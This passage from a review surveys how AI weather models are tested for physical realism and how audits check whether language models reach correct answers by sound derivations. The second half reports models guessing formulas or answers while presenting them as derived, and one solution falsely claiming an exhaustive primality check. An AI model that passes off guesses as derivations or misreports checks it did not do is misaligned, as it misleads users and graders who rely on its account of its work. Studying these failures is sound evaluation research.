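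Ben-Bouallègue relates the three kinds of realism by imagining perfect forecasts. If every forecast equals the observation, the statistics also match, and every forecast is physically possible because it came true. If forecasts and observations only share a distribution, a particular forecast can be wrong, but it still describes weather that could have occurred. If forecasts only obey the laws of physics, they may lack the other two kinds of realism. Conventional models, for example, are built on those laws but still have biases and miss storms.

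Perfect statistics guarantee physically possible sequences of weather maps only if the distribution covers whole sequences. If someone shuffled forty years of real maps, the statistics of individual maps would still be perfect, but the weather would jump from January to July overnight.

Ben-Bouallègue calls the physical test falsification, a term from the philosopher Karl Popper. Popper described how observations can refute a theory, whereas Ben-Bouallègue uses accepted theory to refute forecasts that fall outside what it allows. The term also suits the test because only a failure is decisive. He thinks the test is especially needed for generative AI models, which can produce features that look statistically plausible but that a meteorologist would recognise as mistakes.

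His example of all three kinds is Storm Ciarán, which killed at least 16 people in Europe in November 2023. *Do AI models produce better weather forecasts than physics-based models?* (Charlton-Perez, Dacre and colleagues, 2023) compared forecasts by four AI models and several physics-based ones, all started two days before the winds peaked. The AI models predicted the storm's track well, and their central pressures of 951 to 955 hectopascals (hPa) were close to ECMWF's best estimate of 954. But they predicted peak winds of only 25 to 26 metres per second, when the best estimate was 34 and the physics-based models predicted 30 to 40.

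The AI models also blurred the storm's bent-back front, a narrow boundary between warm and cold air that curls around the centre. The coarse grid of the training data can't fully explain these faults, because ECMWF's physics-based model didn't underestimate the winds when it ran on the same grid.

Ben-Bouallègue counts the track as a success in closeness, the weak winds as a statistical failure and the poorly represented processes as a physical failure. The example makes the distinction clear, but it fits the definitions only loosely. One storm can't establish a statistical bias, and a storm with a weaker front is physically possible. A stricter test would use a situation where physics determines the response.

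### Disturbing a simulated atmosphere

In *Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model*, Hakim and Masanam (2023) created four such situations in Pangu-Weather. Physics limits how fast a disturbance can travel, so warming the air over Indonesia can't immediately change the wind over Europe. Nothing in the model's training imposed this limit, so the researchers expected a local change to produce an immediate global response.

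They began with an average winter or summer atmosphere, which is smoother than any single day in the training data. The model would normally turn this average into something else, so they measured the change it made in one step and subtracted that change at every step:

next state = N(current state) − [N(average) − average] + f

N is one run of the model, and f is a steady forcing, such as heating, which was zero in three of the experiments. With no disturbance, the formula keeps returning the same average atmosphere, so any change is a response to what the researchers added.

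| Disturbance | Response |
| --- | --- |
| Heating of 0.1 °C a day in part of the tropics | Waves spread from the heated region over 20 days and were stronger in the winter hemisphere |
| A trough of low pressure high above the Pacific, east of Japan | A surface storm formed to the east of the trough, and the disturbance reached North America by day 4 |
| Low pressure about 5.5 km up, with no matching wind | Air flowed towards the low and then turned to circle it |
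| A weak low over the tropical Atlantic in late summer | The low became a hurricane if it was deeper than about 5 hPa at the start |

The experiment without a matching wind was probably the furthest from the training data. Outside the tropics, the Earth's rotation deflects moving air, so large-scale winds blow along lines of equal pressure instead of straight into a low, a state called geostrophic balance. After one hour, air in the model was moving towards the low at about 5 metres per second. After three hours it was moving at 10 metres per second and had turned clockwise, and after six it was nearly following the lines of equal pressure. The timing was reasonable, since a Foucault pendulum at that latitude makes a quarter turn in about nine hours. When the researchers moved the low to the equator, the wind turned more slowly, as expected.

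As a control in the hurricane experiment, Hakim and Masanam removed all water vapour from the starting conditions, and a low that had previously grown into a strong storm quickly died out. Real hurricanes depend on moisture because it releases heat as it condenses. Pangu-Weather showed the same dependence on moisture even though it has no formula for condensation.

The expected global response never appeared, and the researchers concluded that the model "has encoded realistic physics". They compared its behaviour with published theory and observations but did not run the same experiments in a physics-based model, so the agreement is mostly in pattern and timing.

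Tests with much smaller disturbances exposed a failure in AI weather models. In the real atmosphere, tiny errors grow faster than large ones, starting in storm clouds and spreading to larger weather systems. This butterfly effect makes detailed forecasts impossible after about two weeks, however good the starting data. Selz and Craig (2023), in *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, ran models several times from slightly different starting conditions and measured how far the winds drifted apart. The starting differences were as large as the uncertainty in current forecasts in one set of runs and a thousand times smaller in another.

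In ICON, a physics-based model, the tiny differences grew very rapidly in the first few hours. In Pangu-Weather, they grew about as slowly as the large ones. The variance between its runs only tripled in three days and ended up five orders of magnitude below ICON's. If errors really grew like this, each improvement in the starting data would add days to the useful forecast, without limit. The usual score did not reveal the problem. After three days, all the models had wind errors of 4.6 to 4.9 metres per second, and Pangu-Weather's was marginally the smallest.

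Bonavita found other physical faults in ordinary forecasts. Over a few days in September 2023, the rising and sinking of air in Pangu-Weather was about 40% weaker than in physics-based forecasts on the same grid. This matters because rising air produces rain. The model's grid points are roughly 28 km apart, but only features more than about 500 to 700 km across had realistic strength. More than five days ahead, it predicted a central pressure of 986 hPa for Typhoon Doksuri. ECMWF's physics-based model predicted 957 hPa, and the true figure was 944 hPa.

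These results don't contradict those of Hakim and Masanam, who tested whether a sizeable disturbance produces the right pattern. Bonavita looked at the strength of small features, and Selz and Craig looked at the growth of small errors. Pangu-Weather seems to have learned a good deal about how large weather systems move and much less about what happens inside them.

### When the score is also the training target

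The blurring comes from the scores themselves. Suppose a storm will hit one of three towns, each equally likely. The wind will be 30 metres per second in that town and 10 in the other two. The table gives the average error of three possible forecasts.

| Forecast | Mean absolute error | Mean squared error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A storm in one town, picked at random | 8.9 | 178 |
| A wind of 16.7 in all three towns | 8.9 | 89 |
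| No storm anywhere | 6.7 | 133 |

A network trained to minimise squared error will tend to forecast moderate wind everywhere, a pattern that can't happen. One trained to minimise absolute error, as Pangu-Weather was, will leave out the storm, much as always forecasting "no tornado" scored better than Finley's forecasts. The forecast that looks like real weather scores worst on squared error and ties for worst on absolute error. Meteorologists call this the double penalty, because a misplaced storm counts as an error both where it was forecast and where it struck.

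More than 200 experts discussed how to evaluate AI forecasts at an October 2025 workshop held by two international working groups on forecasting. According to *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence Weather Prediction* (2025), a report by the World Meteorological Organization, a central message was that AI developers now train models with scores that forecasters originally applied to finished forecasts, so the choice of score shapes the model. Some scores make forecasts too smooth, and others make models predict too much rain.

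Bröcker and colleagues also ask whether it is circular to train and evaluate a model with the same score. A different evaluation score would avoid the circularity, but they wonder whether it would put AI models at an unfair disadvantage. After the workshop, researchers planned a joint comparison of AI and physics-based models that includes physical consistency checks as well as the basic scores.

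Changing the training target can remove most of the smoothness. Bröcker and colleagues note that newer models, which produce a set of possible forecasts, show very little of it. But in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) found that such models still lack the butterfly effect. They attribute this to the training data, which leave out small and fast processes.

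They tested the idea on a toy atmosphere with 8 slow variables, representing large weather systems, and 256 fast ones. All their networks had the same design and minimised the same squared error, but some were trained on more detailed data than others. The networks trained only on the slow variables, at long intervals, forecast them well and showed no butterfly effect. Those trained on all the variables, at every time step, showed very fast error growth and forecast the slow variables about seven times worse.

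Pangu-Weather showed a similar trade-off. Huawei trained four versions, with time steps of 24, 6, 3 and 1 hours. Hassanzadeh and colleagues found that with shorter steps, small differences grew more like they do in a physics-based model, but the useful range of the forecasts fell from 9.3 days with the 24-hour step to 2.0 days with the 1-hour step. Their explanation is that a network trained on coarse data learns the average effect of small processes on large ones, but not the errors those processes would add to the forecast. If they are right, the model is accurate partly because it leaves out some of the physics.

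The toy atmosphere supports this explanation better than Pangu-Weather does. Pangu-Weather's hourly version runs 24 times for each day of forecast, and Bonavita notes that running an imperfect model repeatedly makes errors build up quickly, which could account for some of the lost accuracy. Hassanzadeh and colleagues also do not claim that the hourly version has the real butterfly effect, partly because it produces too much variation at the smallest scales.

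They found another sign of missing physics by training networks to predict the past. Friction and mixing can't be undone, so a conventional model run backwards soon becomes unstable. A network trained on ERA5 gave useful "forecasts" up to 6.5 days into the past, compared with 9.1 days into the future. This may not matter for predicting next week's weather, but it is more worrying in a model meant for climate projections, which have to hold under conditions outside the training data.

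### Scoring the structure of extreme weather

*ExtremePhysBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark that checks how wind, temperature and moisture fit together during extreme weather. It covers 820 events from 2022 to 2025: 314 of extreme heat, 106 of extreme cold, 275 of heavy precipitation and 125 tropical cyclones that reached land. The researchers chose the events without looking at any model's forecasts. Forecasting each event from several starting times gives 6,317 tasks.

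Ten of the 25 diagnostics apply to every event, and five more are specific to each of three groups: heat and cold, precipitation, and cyclones. One of the precipitation diagnostics combines wind and humidity to find where wind is bringing water vapour together. A model could have fairly small errors in each and still send the moisture to the wrong place.

The researchers compute each diagnostic from the forecast and from ERA5, and take the RMSE between the two results, E. They convert it into a score *q* between 0 and 100:

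*q* = 100 × exp[−(E/S)²]

S is a fixed scale for each diagnostic, equal to the diagnostic's characteristic size multiplied by a chosen tolerance. An error of half S gives 78 points, an error equal to S gives 37, and an error of twice S gives 2. The researchers group related diagnostics into families and average within each family, then across families, so a process with more diagnostics doesn't get more weight. The overall score uses only the ten shared diagnostics.

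They tested six AI models and GFS, a physics-based model from the United States.

| Model | Overall | Heat | Tropical cyclones | Winds near the cyclone's centre |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FengWu | 46.0 | 59.6 | 57.8 | 69.7 |
| Aurora | 42.6 | 54.4 | 62.1 | 87.2 |
| GraphCast | 42.4 | 56.2 | 60.9 | 83.4 |
| Pangu-Weather | 42.1 | 55.6 | 58.4 | 80.0 |
| SFNO | 38.0 | 50.7 | 58.6 | 81.8 |
| FourCastNet 3 | 35.5 | 45.1 | 54.4 | 81.7 |
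| GFS | 26.8 | 35.2 | 41.7 | 62.8 |

FengWu ranks first overall and on heat but fifth on cyclones, where its weakest result relative to the other AI models is for winds near the centre. Ranking the models by ordinary errors in wind, temperature, humidity and pressure-surface height agrees fairly closely with the overall physics ranking (correlation 0.89). The correlation drops to 0.70 for cyclones, so the physical diagnostics add more information there.

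AI weather models with similar forecast errors can have very different physics scores. Wang and colleagues compared Pangu-Weather and GraphCast on tropical cyclone Meari, using 15 fields (five variables at three heights). The two models' errors differed by no more than 10% in any field, but their physics scores were 9.51 points apart. In one heatwave, Aurora's field errors were 26% larger than FourCastNet 3's, yet Aurora had the higher physics score, 59.0 against 46.1. The researchers picked these cases as illustrations, so the cases don't show how often such mismatches occur.

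GFS, the only model in the table built on physical equations, has the lowest physics score, partly because the AI models started from ERA5, which also served as the reference, while GFS started from its own data. Scoring GFS against its own analyses raised its overall result to 30.3, still below every AI model. A more basic reason is that the benchmark measures agreement with ERA5. This is closeness in Ben-Bouallègue's terms, applied to relationships between variables, so a forecast of a physically possible storm that didn't happen would score badly.

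### Altering a cyclone inside GraphCast

An evaluator can also look at a model's activations, the numbers a neural network computes between its input and its output. In *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, MacMillan and Ouellette (2025) did this with Google DeepMind's GraphCast. GraphCast covers the globe with 40,962 points and computes 512 numbers for each point at each of its 16 layers.

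Most of these numbers mean little on their own, so the researchers trained a sparse autoencoder, a tool borrowed from research on language models. It rewrites the 512 numbers at a point as a combination of at most 32 patterns, called features, from a dictionary of 4,096. One feature rose and fell with the extent of Arctic sea ice, although GraphCast receives no data on ice. Others followed the layout of the model's grid.

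Feature 3243 was active near tropical cyclones. As a cyclone detector, it had an F1 score of 0.48, where 1 means that it finds every cyclone point with no false alarms. The best single activation scored 0.01. But a feature active near cyclones might only be responding to spinning air, and GraphCast might not use it to predict storms.

MacMillan and Ouellette tested this by changing the feature while GraphCast was forecasting Hurricane Ida. The forecast started on 28 August 2021, when the storm was rapidly strengthening. At each of 40 six-hour steps, they multiplied the feature by a fixed factor between 0.5 and 1.5 and left the rest of that layer's activations alone. The higher the factor, the stronger the storm. The storm kept roughly to its path and faded over land at every factor except 1.5, where it grew to an impossible strength.

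They then checked whether the altered storms made physical sense. Air circling a hurricane stays on its path because the pull towards the low pressure balances the outward forces:

*g* × ∂Z/∂*r* = *v*²/*r* + *fv*

Here *g* is gravity, ∂Z/∂*r* is the slope of a surface of equal pressure, *v* is the wind speed around the eye, *r* is the distance from the eye, and *f* measures the effect of the Earth's rotation. At moderate settings, the wind calculated from the pressure closely matched the wind in the forecast, so changing one feature had changed wind and pressure together in the right proportion.

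This is causal evidence that GraphCast uses the feature to predict a storm's strength, whereas the sea-ice result is only a correlation. It is less clear that the feature represents a whole cyclone, because later layers may repair inconsistencies whatever their source. MacMillan and Ouellette leave this possibility open.

Later work also makes it doubtful that GraphCast has a single feature for cyclones. In *Tropical Cyclone Attributes in Sparse Autoencoder Features of an AI Weather Model*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained five autoencoders on the same layer and studied 205 cyclones. In each autoencoder, information about a storm's position, intensity and pressure pattern was spread over several features. The best position feature had a median F1 of 0.51 in one autoencoder but 0.35 in another, so how well a single feature captures a cyclone depends partly on which autoencoder is used.

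Liu and colleagues also found that in the deeper layers, the best position feature matched the storm's location six hours later more closely than its current location. This is consistent with the model moving the storm forward layer by layer, but it is weak evidence for that method, since any network that outputs the later map has to compute the later position, whatever method it uses.

### What a passed test leaves open

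A model that replayed a recording of real weather at half speed would pass every check that looks at one moment at a time. Each frame would be a real state of the atmosphere, with the right balance between wind and pressure and no air appearing or vanishing. But the model's storms would arrive late, and a test of how fast storms move would catch this error.

Passing a given set of tests doesn't prove that an AI model has the right dynamics, and the same is true of conventional models. *Evaluating Dynamical Fidelity through Predictive Structure in Physical Representations* adds that an AI model that passes could still have dynamics very far from the truth. Evaluators can check a physical law only at the spacing and time step of their data, so a model might violate it between those points.

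The paper's partial remedy is to derive the tests from the reference data. Experts choose the physical quantities, here waves and winds in the stratosphere, and a search through ERA5 finds which earlier conditions predict later ones. The researchers fix those relationships before they look at any AI model. Pangu-Weather, GraphCast and FengWu each departed from them in different ways that ordinary forecast errors didn't reveal. This approach can catch more kinds of errors, but a model could still go wrong in a quantity the experts left out.

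Realistic output can also come from an unrealistic process. In *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (2026), a follow-up to their first experiment, Selz and Craig tested six AI models, including Pangu-Weather and GraphCast. Some showed the rapid early growth of tiny errors that Pangu-Weather had lacked, and an evaluator who measured only the speed of growth might have credited them with simulating the butterfly effect. But the growth came from numerical noise in the computation rather than from storm clouds, and in some models it depended on whether the researchers used a GPU or a CPU.

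## Audits of how models reach correct answers

In an audit, researchers collect ordinary solutions and have a grader, either a person or another model, judge the method as well as the answer. The grader can do this because language models usually write out their working, unlike AI weather models, whose physics meteorologists have to test indirectly. In August 2026, Ren and colleagues published a detailed audit of 3,528 solutions by eleven models to hard questions in mathematics, physics and chemistry.

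### What counts as a shortcut

The researchers looked for a fault they call solution hacking. Let C(q) be the ability that question q is meant to test, and M(q) the set of methods that experts would accept as using that ability. A solution is a hack if its final answer is correct but, at an essential step, it replaces C(q) with a method outside M(q). Nobody writes M(q) down, so the grader has to decide what belongs in it, using the three tests described earlier.

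Ren and colleagues classify two chemistry solutions differently, although both try out candidate compounds. In the first, the model had to identify a metal salt. It derived an equation linking the two unknown masses, then tried iron, checked every condition and used the equation to rule out other candidates. They count this solution as clean. In the second, the model had to identify a thallium salt that is 81% metal by mass. It recalled thallium sulfate, confirmed that the percentage matched, and stopped. This solution counts as a hack because the model never checked that thallium carbonate (87%) and thallium nitrate (77%) don't fit.

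Ren and colleagues sort hacks into five strategies and a residual group. The percentages are shares of the hacks in each subject.

| Strategy | What the model does | Mathematics | Physics | Chemistry |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Numerical search | Homes in on a value by repeated calculation | 9.1 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Enumeration | Tries candidates until one fits | 7.2 | 0.7 | 4.3 |
| Pattern guessing | Extends a pattern from a few cases without proof | 8.4 | 2.2 | 0.7 |
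| Formula guessing | Recalls or assumes a formula it should derive | 44.0 | 65.5 | 18.8 |
| Answer guessing | Proposes an answer and checks only that it fits | 24.7 | 11.5 | 60.1 |
| Other | For example, solves a simpler problem instead | 6.7 | 18.7 | 14.5 |

In one physics example, the task was to find the shape of a hanging elastic rope with zero natural length. The model got stuck on the tensions, wrote that it remembered the answer was a parabola, and added a two-line justification. The percentages are rough because graders often disagree on the type of shortcut. An expert and an early version of the model grader chose the same category for only 48% of the 67 solutions that both had called hacks.

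The prime-number search described earlier, which Ren and colleagues feature most prominently, is a weaker example than these. They say it meets all three tests for a hack, but the matching product fully proves the answer. The search also may not bypass the tested ability, because the idea of taking the sixth root makes it short enough to carry out. Their other cases are more convincing, but some of the correct answers they count as hacks may be valid proofs that the question writer didn't have in mind.

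### Expert labels and the panel of models

To calibrate their graders, Ren and colleagues had 21 PhD-level experts label 300 solutions by GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The experts worked blind, without information that could sway their verdicts. They labelled 103 solutions as hacks (35.2%) and 190 as clean, which leaves seven of the 300 unaccounted for. Only one expert labelled each solution and later reviewed the label, so the rate of disagreement between experts is unknown.

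The same three models then judged the full set of solutions as a panel. Each read the question and the solution without the reference answer, and the panel flagged a solution as a hack if at least two models voted "hack". No model judged its own work, so when a panel member had written the solution, both of the other models had to vote "hack".

The panel agreed with the experts on 75.4% of the labelled solutions, while a grader that never flagged anything would have agreed on 65%. The panel caught 63 of the 103 hacks (61%) and wrongly flagged 32 of the 190 clean solutions (17%).

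Ren and colleagues examined why an earlier single-model grader had disagreed with the experts. In one solution, the model claimed to have checked exhaustively that a number was prime, but the number equals 23² × 1,867. The expert did the arithmetic and caught the false claim, while the grader accepted it. Ren and colleagues conclude that the grader judged whether the text looked like a derivation, whereas the experts checked whether the model had done the work.

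### More shortcuts on harder questions

The panel flagged 2.2% of solutions to textbook problems, 28.3% to competition problems and 37.4% to questions from Humanity's Last Exam. These figures overstate the rise because they include wrong answers, which the definition of a hack excludes, and models guess more when they are stuck. The two harder groups also include weaker models. With only the strongest current model from each family, the rates are 2.2%, 16.1% and 26.3%, still a twelvefold increase from the first group to the last. The paper gives an overall rate of 33.2% on hard questions, which matches the average of the six models in its first run. The average of all eleven models is 28.6%.

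Difficulty isn't the only thing that affects how often the panel flags solutions. It flagged 42% of solutions to the mathematics questions in Humanity's Last Exam but only 16% on PHYBench, a physics benchmark that is among the hardest in the study. Ren and colleagues suggest that whole numbers and names are easier to guess and check than formulas, but they don't claim to have shown that this causes the difference.

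For someone reading a leaderboard, the more useful figure is the share of *correct* answers that are hacks. Ren and colleagues use it to calculate derivation-adjusted accuracy, the share of all questions that a model answers correctly without a hack:

derivation-adjusted accuracy = accuracy × (1 − share of correct answers that are hacks)

For GPT-5.5, this is 48.1% × (1 − 0.210) = 38.0%.

| Model | Accuracy (%) | Correct answers flagged (%) | Adjusted accuracy (%) |
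| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 48.1 | 21.0 | 38.0 |
| Kimi-K3 | 46.9 | 11.0 | 41.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 45.7 | 23.9 | 34.8 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 45.6 | 17.8 | 37.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.0 | 8.2 | 40.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 42.0 | 21.2 | 33.1 |
| GLM-5.2 | 37.4 | 19.5 | 30.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.0 | 23.7 | 26.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 19.6 | 19.0 | 15.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 11.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 10.1 | 44.1 | 5.7 |

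GPT-5.5 leads on accuracy, but Moonshot AI's Kimi-K3 leads after the adjustment, and Gemini 3.1 Pro rises from fifth to second. The new order at the top is uncertain. With about 320 solutions per model, each score has a standard error of nearly 3 points. Gemini also benefited from the rule against self-grading, because a hack in its solutions counted only if both remaining graders flagged it, rather than two out of three. Kimi-K3 gave no response to 7.2% of the questions. If the accuracy figures leave those out, counting them as wrong would lower its adjusted score to about 38.7%, behind Gemini and barely ahead of GPT-5.5.

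Wen and colleagues argue that rewarding correct answers should encourage sound reasoning, as long as sound reasoning is more likely to reach them. In these results, hacked solutions from Claude Opus 4.7 and Qwen3.7-Max were right slightly more often than clean ones, so training on answers alone would not favor derivations in those models, at least on questions like these. GPT-4.1's hacks were right only about 7% of the time. Ren and colleagues suspect that models hack because they are trained on answers alone, but they haven't tested this.

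### Whether the rates are lower bounds

Ren and colleagues call all their rates lower bounds, because the panel missed more hacks (40) than it wrongly flagged clean solutions (32). But that comparison depends on how many hacks the labelled sample contained. If the panel's error rates are the same everywhere, then:

reported rate = 0.61 × true rate + 0.17 × (1 − true rate)

The panel overestimates the share of solutions that are hacks when the true share is below about 30%, and underestimates it above that. At 0.17 / (0.17 + 0.39), or about 30%, the number of clean solutions it flags by mistake equals the number of hacks it misses. If half of all solutions are hacks, the panel reports 39%. If a tenth are hacks, it reports 21%, more than double the true share, because there are many more clean solutions to flag by mistake.

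Solving for the true rate gives a correction:

true rate = (reported rate − 0.17) / (0.61 − 0.17)

The correction raises the rate for Humanity's Last Exam from 37.4% to 46% but lowers the rate for competition problems from 28.3% to 26%. Among correct answers, ten of the eleven models have reported rates below 30%, so the correction lowers all ten. GPT-5.5's rate falls from 21.0% to about 9%, while GPT-4.1's rises from 44.1% to about 62%.

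The corrected rates for Kimi-K3 and Gemini are below zero, which is impossible. The panel's error rates therefore can't be the same everywhere. On the textbook problems, the panel flagged only 2.2% of solutions in total, so its false-alarm rate there must have been far below 17%.

The error rates may not transfer, partly because of how Ren and colleagues chose the labelled sample. To get enough hacks to study, they stratified the sample to include more solutions that the earlier grader had flagged. The sample therefore has too many clean solutions that look suspicious and too few hacks that look clean. If the panel tends to agree with the earlier grader, both the 17% and the 61% are too high for ordinary solutions. Lowering either figure makes under-counting more likely, which supports Ren and colleagues.

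They also used the earlier grader to correct their estimates for the stratification. Experts had confirmed 63% of the grader's flags and found hacks in 21% of the solutions it passed. Weighting rates like these by how often the grader flagged ordinary solutions raised the estimates for the three labelled models from 31% to about 37% in mathematics, from 13% to 22% in physics and from 21% to 38% in chemistry. Recalculating with the paper's overall error rates for each subject gives roughly 33%, 21% and 33%, a smaller rise in mathematics and chemistry.

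The earlier grader probably under-counted hacks among all solutions by those three models. The range of 8.2% to 44.1% is less certain and could be too high or too low, because it covers only correct answers from eight other models, while the known error rates combine correct and incorrect answers. To settle this, two experts would need to label a random sample of correct answers from each model.

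### Forbidding shortcuts

Ren and colleagues also tested the effect of ruling out shortcuts in the instructions and letting the model write that it can't solve the problem rigorously. They tried four versions of the instructions on the three panel models, with 1,008 solutions per version.

| Instruction | Accuracy (%) | Solutions flagged (%) | Adjusted accuracy (%) | Abstained (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
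| Ordinary | 41.5 | 22.3 | 34.7 | 0.0 |
| List of banned shortcuts | 38.3 | 10.5 | 34.8 | 13.2 |
| Prove that the answer is the only one possible | 37.6 | 9.6 | 34.1 | 16.5 |
| Grading rule, with justified enumeration allowed | 39.8 | 12.6 | 35.1 | 13.1 |
| Name the method first, then mark each key step as derived or guessed | 33.3 | 6.9 | 31.3 | 22.5 |

With the first three restrictions, accuracy fell by 2 to 4 points while adjusted accuracy barely changed. This fits the view that the lost points had come from shortcuts. The strictest version was too restrictive. It reduced accuracy by 8.2 points and adjusted accuracy by 3.4, so about two-fifths of the loss came from answers the panel would have accepted. Claude Opus 4.7 had the largest drop in adjusted accuracy, from 41.2% to 33.0%, while Gemini's fell only from 43.2% to 42.6%.

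On competition mathematics, asking models to prove that their answer was the only one possible raised adjusted accuracy from 51.9% to 56.2%. Apparently the models could derive some of those answers but didn't until asked for proof.

The drop in flagged solutions is weaker evidence than the drop in accuracy or the abstentions, because it depends on the panel's judgement of the method. Ren and colleagues built both the instructions and the panel from the same expert labels, so a model that followed the instructions may have learned to make a guess look like a derivation, the kind of text that had fooled the earlier grader. Smaller models may respond differently. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) reports that open models with 8 to 72 billion parameters almost never abstained when given a single line of instruction, and attributes this to the kind of model.

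### Experts marking proofs

A grader marking a proof only has to decide whether the argument is valid, without working out what the author intended. In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) gave eleven models the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), a competition for top high-school students that requires full proofs. Each model tried every problem four times, and two experts marked each solution out of seven.

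The best model, the May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1, averaged 12.6 points out of 42, and seven of the eleven models scored below 5%. In competitions that ask only for a number, leading models of the time did about as well as top human contestants. Petrov and colleagues thought one likely reason for the difference was that models often found a pattern in small cases and asserted without proof that it always held. This can still produce a correct number.

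The experts also found a case where training to produce a final answer led a model to answer wrongly after correct work. In problem 5, the model QwQ correctly worked out that all even numbers satisfied the condition, but it boxed only the number 2 as its final answer, apparently because it assumed that the answer had to be a single integer.

*The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) measured the share of correct answers with bad arguments more directly than USAMO scores, which don't give that share because most USAMO problems have no separate final answer. Experts marked the proofs in solutions that reached the right answer to problems from MathArena, a set of competition questions with final answers. When a valid proof was also required, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell by only 8% and OpenAI's o3's by almost 30%, although the two models had similar final-answer accuracy.

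Two experts marked about a tenth of the corpus of 5,062 proofs, and they agreed on 90.4% of those. If each expert errs independently with probability *p*, they agree with probability (1 − *p*)² + *p*², which makes *p* about 5%. That error rate is small compared with o3's loss but not compared with Gemini's. If experts were as likely to reject a valid proof as to accept an invalid one, 8% marked invalid would mean that only about 3% were invalid. But Dekoninck and colleagues report that most disagreements arose because one expert had overlooked a mistake, so the true figure for Gemini could just as well be above 8%.

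The latest results are far better. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović et al., 2026) reports that GPT-5.5 scored 98.2% on the 2026 USAMO. Three models graded each proof, the lowest grade counted, and the team then reviewed every solution by hand. For two geometry problems with pages of algebra, the reviewers assumed that the grading models had found all the errors. Other models still scored lower on proofs than on final answers. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 78.3% on final-answer competitions but 47.0% on the USAMO, though these were different problems.

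Ren and colleagues' panel flagged 21% of correct answers from the same model, GPT-5.5. The two results are compatible because the tasks differed. USAMO problems require a proof, whereas Ren and colleagues told the model to show its full reasoning but gave credit for the final answer, and many of their questions were harder or came from other subjects. A model that can write a proof may not do so when a final answer is enough to get credit.

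MathArena now uses questions from recent research papers. One of its tests asks models to prove statements that are known to be false. Any claimed proof must be wrong, so the grader doesn't have to follow the mathematics. In the August 2026 edition, none of GPT-6 Astra's 168 responses claimed a proof. The model called the statement false in 77 and said it couldn't prove it in the other 91. On a companion set of final-answer questions, it presented all 13 of its wrong answers as guesses. A year earlier, in the Open Proof Corpus, models had admitted failure in only 114 of more than 1,700 incorrect solutions. If models keep labelling their guesses this consistently, an evaluator could also count the correct answers labelled as guesses.

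Even mathematicians need a rule for how many gaps a valid proof may contain. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* describes a test in which paid experts spent two days marking AI proofs of research problems. They accepted a proof if its flaws were minor and easy to patch, which journals call "accept with minor revisions", but some proofs were borderline even by that standard.

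### Rules, steps and languages

Beger and colleagues' coloured-grid puzzles come from the ConceptARC benchmark. *Right Answers, Wrong Reasons* used a second model to score the reasoning in 480 attempts at such puzzles, regardless of whether the final grid was right. In 38% of the attempts, either flawed reasoning led to a correct grid or sound reasoning led to a wrong one. Because this figure combines both cases, it can't be compared directly with Ren and colleagues' rates for correct answers.

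The highest rates of flawed reasoning behind correct answers come from small models. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (Advani, 2026) studied three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on school mathematics, science questions and questions that require combining several facts. Three other models scored each reasoning step 1 (correct), 0.5 (partly flawed) or 0 (wrong), and reasoning counted as flawed if its average score was below 0.8. By this measure, 50% of Mistral-7B's correct answers had flawed reasoning, as did 55% of Llama-3-8B's and 69% of Qwen-2.5-7B's.

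In Advani's opening example, a model is asked for 15% of 80. It multiplies by 0.2 instead of 0.15 and then writes that 80 × 0.2 is 12. The product is 16, so the second mistake cancels the first and the model's answer is correct.

The reasoning there is plainly bad, but the cut-off gives odd results in other cases. One wrong step in a four-step solution gives an average of 0.75, which counts as flawed. Two wrong steps in a ten-step solution give 0.8, which passes, even if one of them ruins the argument. A two-step solution fails if a single step is partly flawed. Advani acknowledges that averaging can miss failures of the whole argument. The scores also come from older models (GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash), and agreement among these models doesn't show that a human expert would agree with them.

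Ovalle, Ross and colleagues (2025) used a much less demanding test in *Beg to Differ*. They collected about 65,000 answers to multiple-choice questions in six languages, translated them into English and removed the final choice from each. A model then read the remaining text and picked the option that text supported. The reasoning counted as inconsistent if this option differed from the original answer or if the text was inconclusive. Reasoning that contained false claims could still count as consistent if it led to the stated answer.

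The published rates were 1% to 3% in English and 9% to 13% in Korean, but these include wrong answers. For correct answers alone, the rates are 0.6% to 2.0% in English and 6% to 9% in Korean, calculated from the published rates, each model's accuracy and its rate on wrong answers.

The method may explain part of the gap between languages. A bad translation can make a good argument inconclusive, and Ovalle and colleagues checked translation quality on only 30 Spanish answers. Their grader also chose the same option as the human annotators in only 15 of 24 test cases (62.5%). The reported percentages are therefore not very reliable.

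### Why the estimates range from 1% to 69%

| Study | What counts as a fault | Questions | Grader | Share of correct answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ovalle and colleagues | The text doesn't lead to the stated answer | Multiple-choice, mostly factual | One model | 0.6–2.0% in English, 6–9% in Korean |
| Dekoninck and colleagues | Invalid proof | Competition mathematics | Human experts | 8% to almost 30% |
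| Yeadon and colleagues | Any false step | Physics from Humanity's Last Exam | Physicists and models | 16% |
| Ren and colleagues | Shortcut at an essential step | Competitions and Humanity's Last Exam | Three models | 8.2–44.1% |
| Advani | Average step score below 0.8 | School mathematics, science, general knowledge | Three older models | 50–69% |

These studies differ in several respects at once, so the table alone can't explain the spread. Comparisons within single studies are more informative.

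The choice of grader alone can nearly double the share of solutions flagged. When Ren and colleagues had each panel model judge the same 300 solutions, Gemini flagged 26.4%, Claude 25.8% and GPT-5.2 46.4%.

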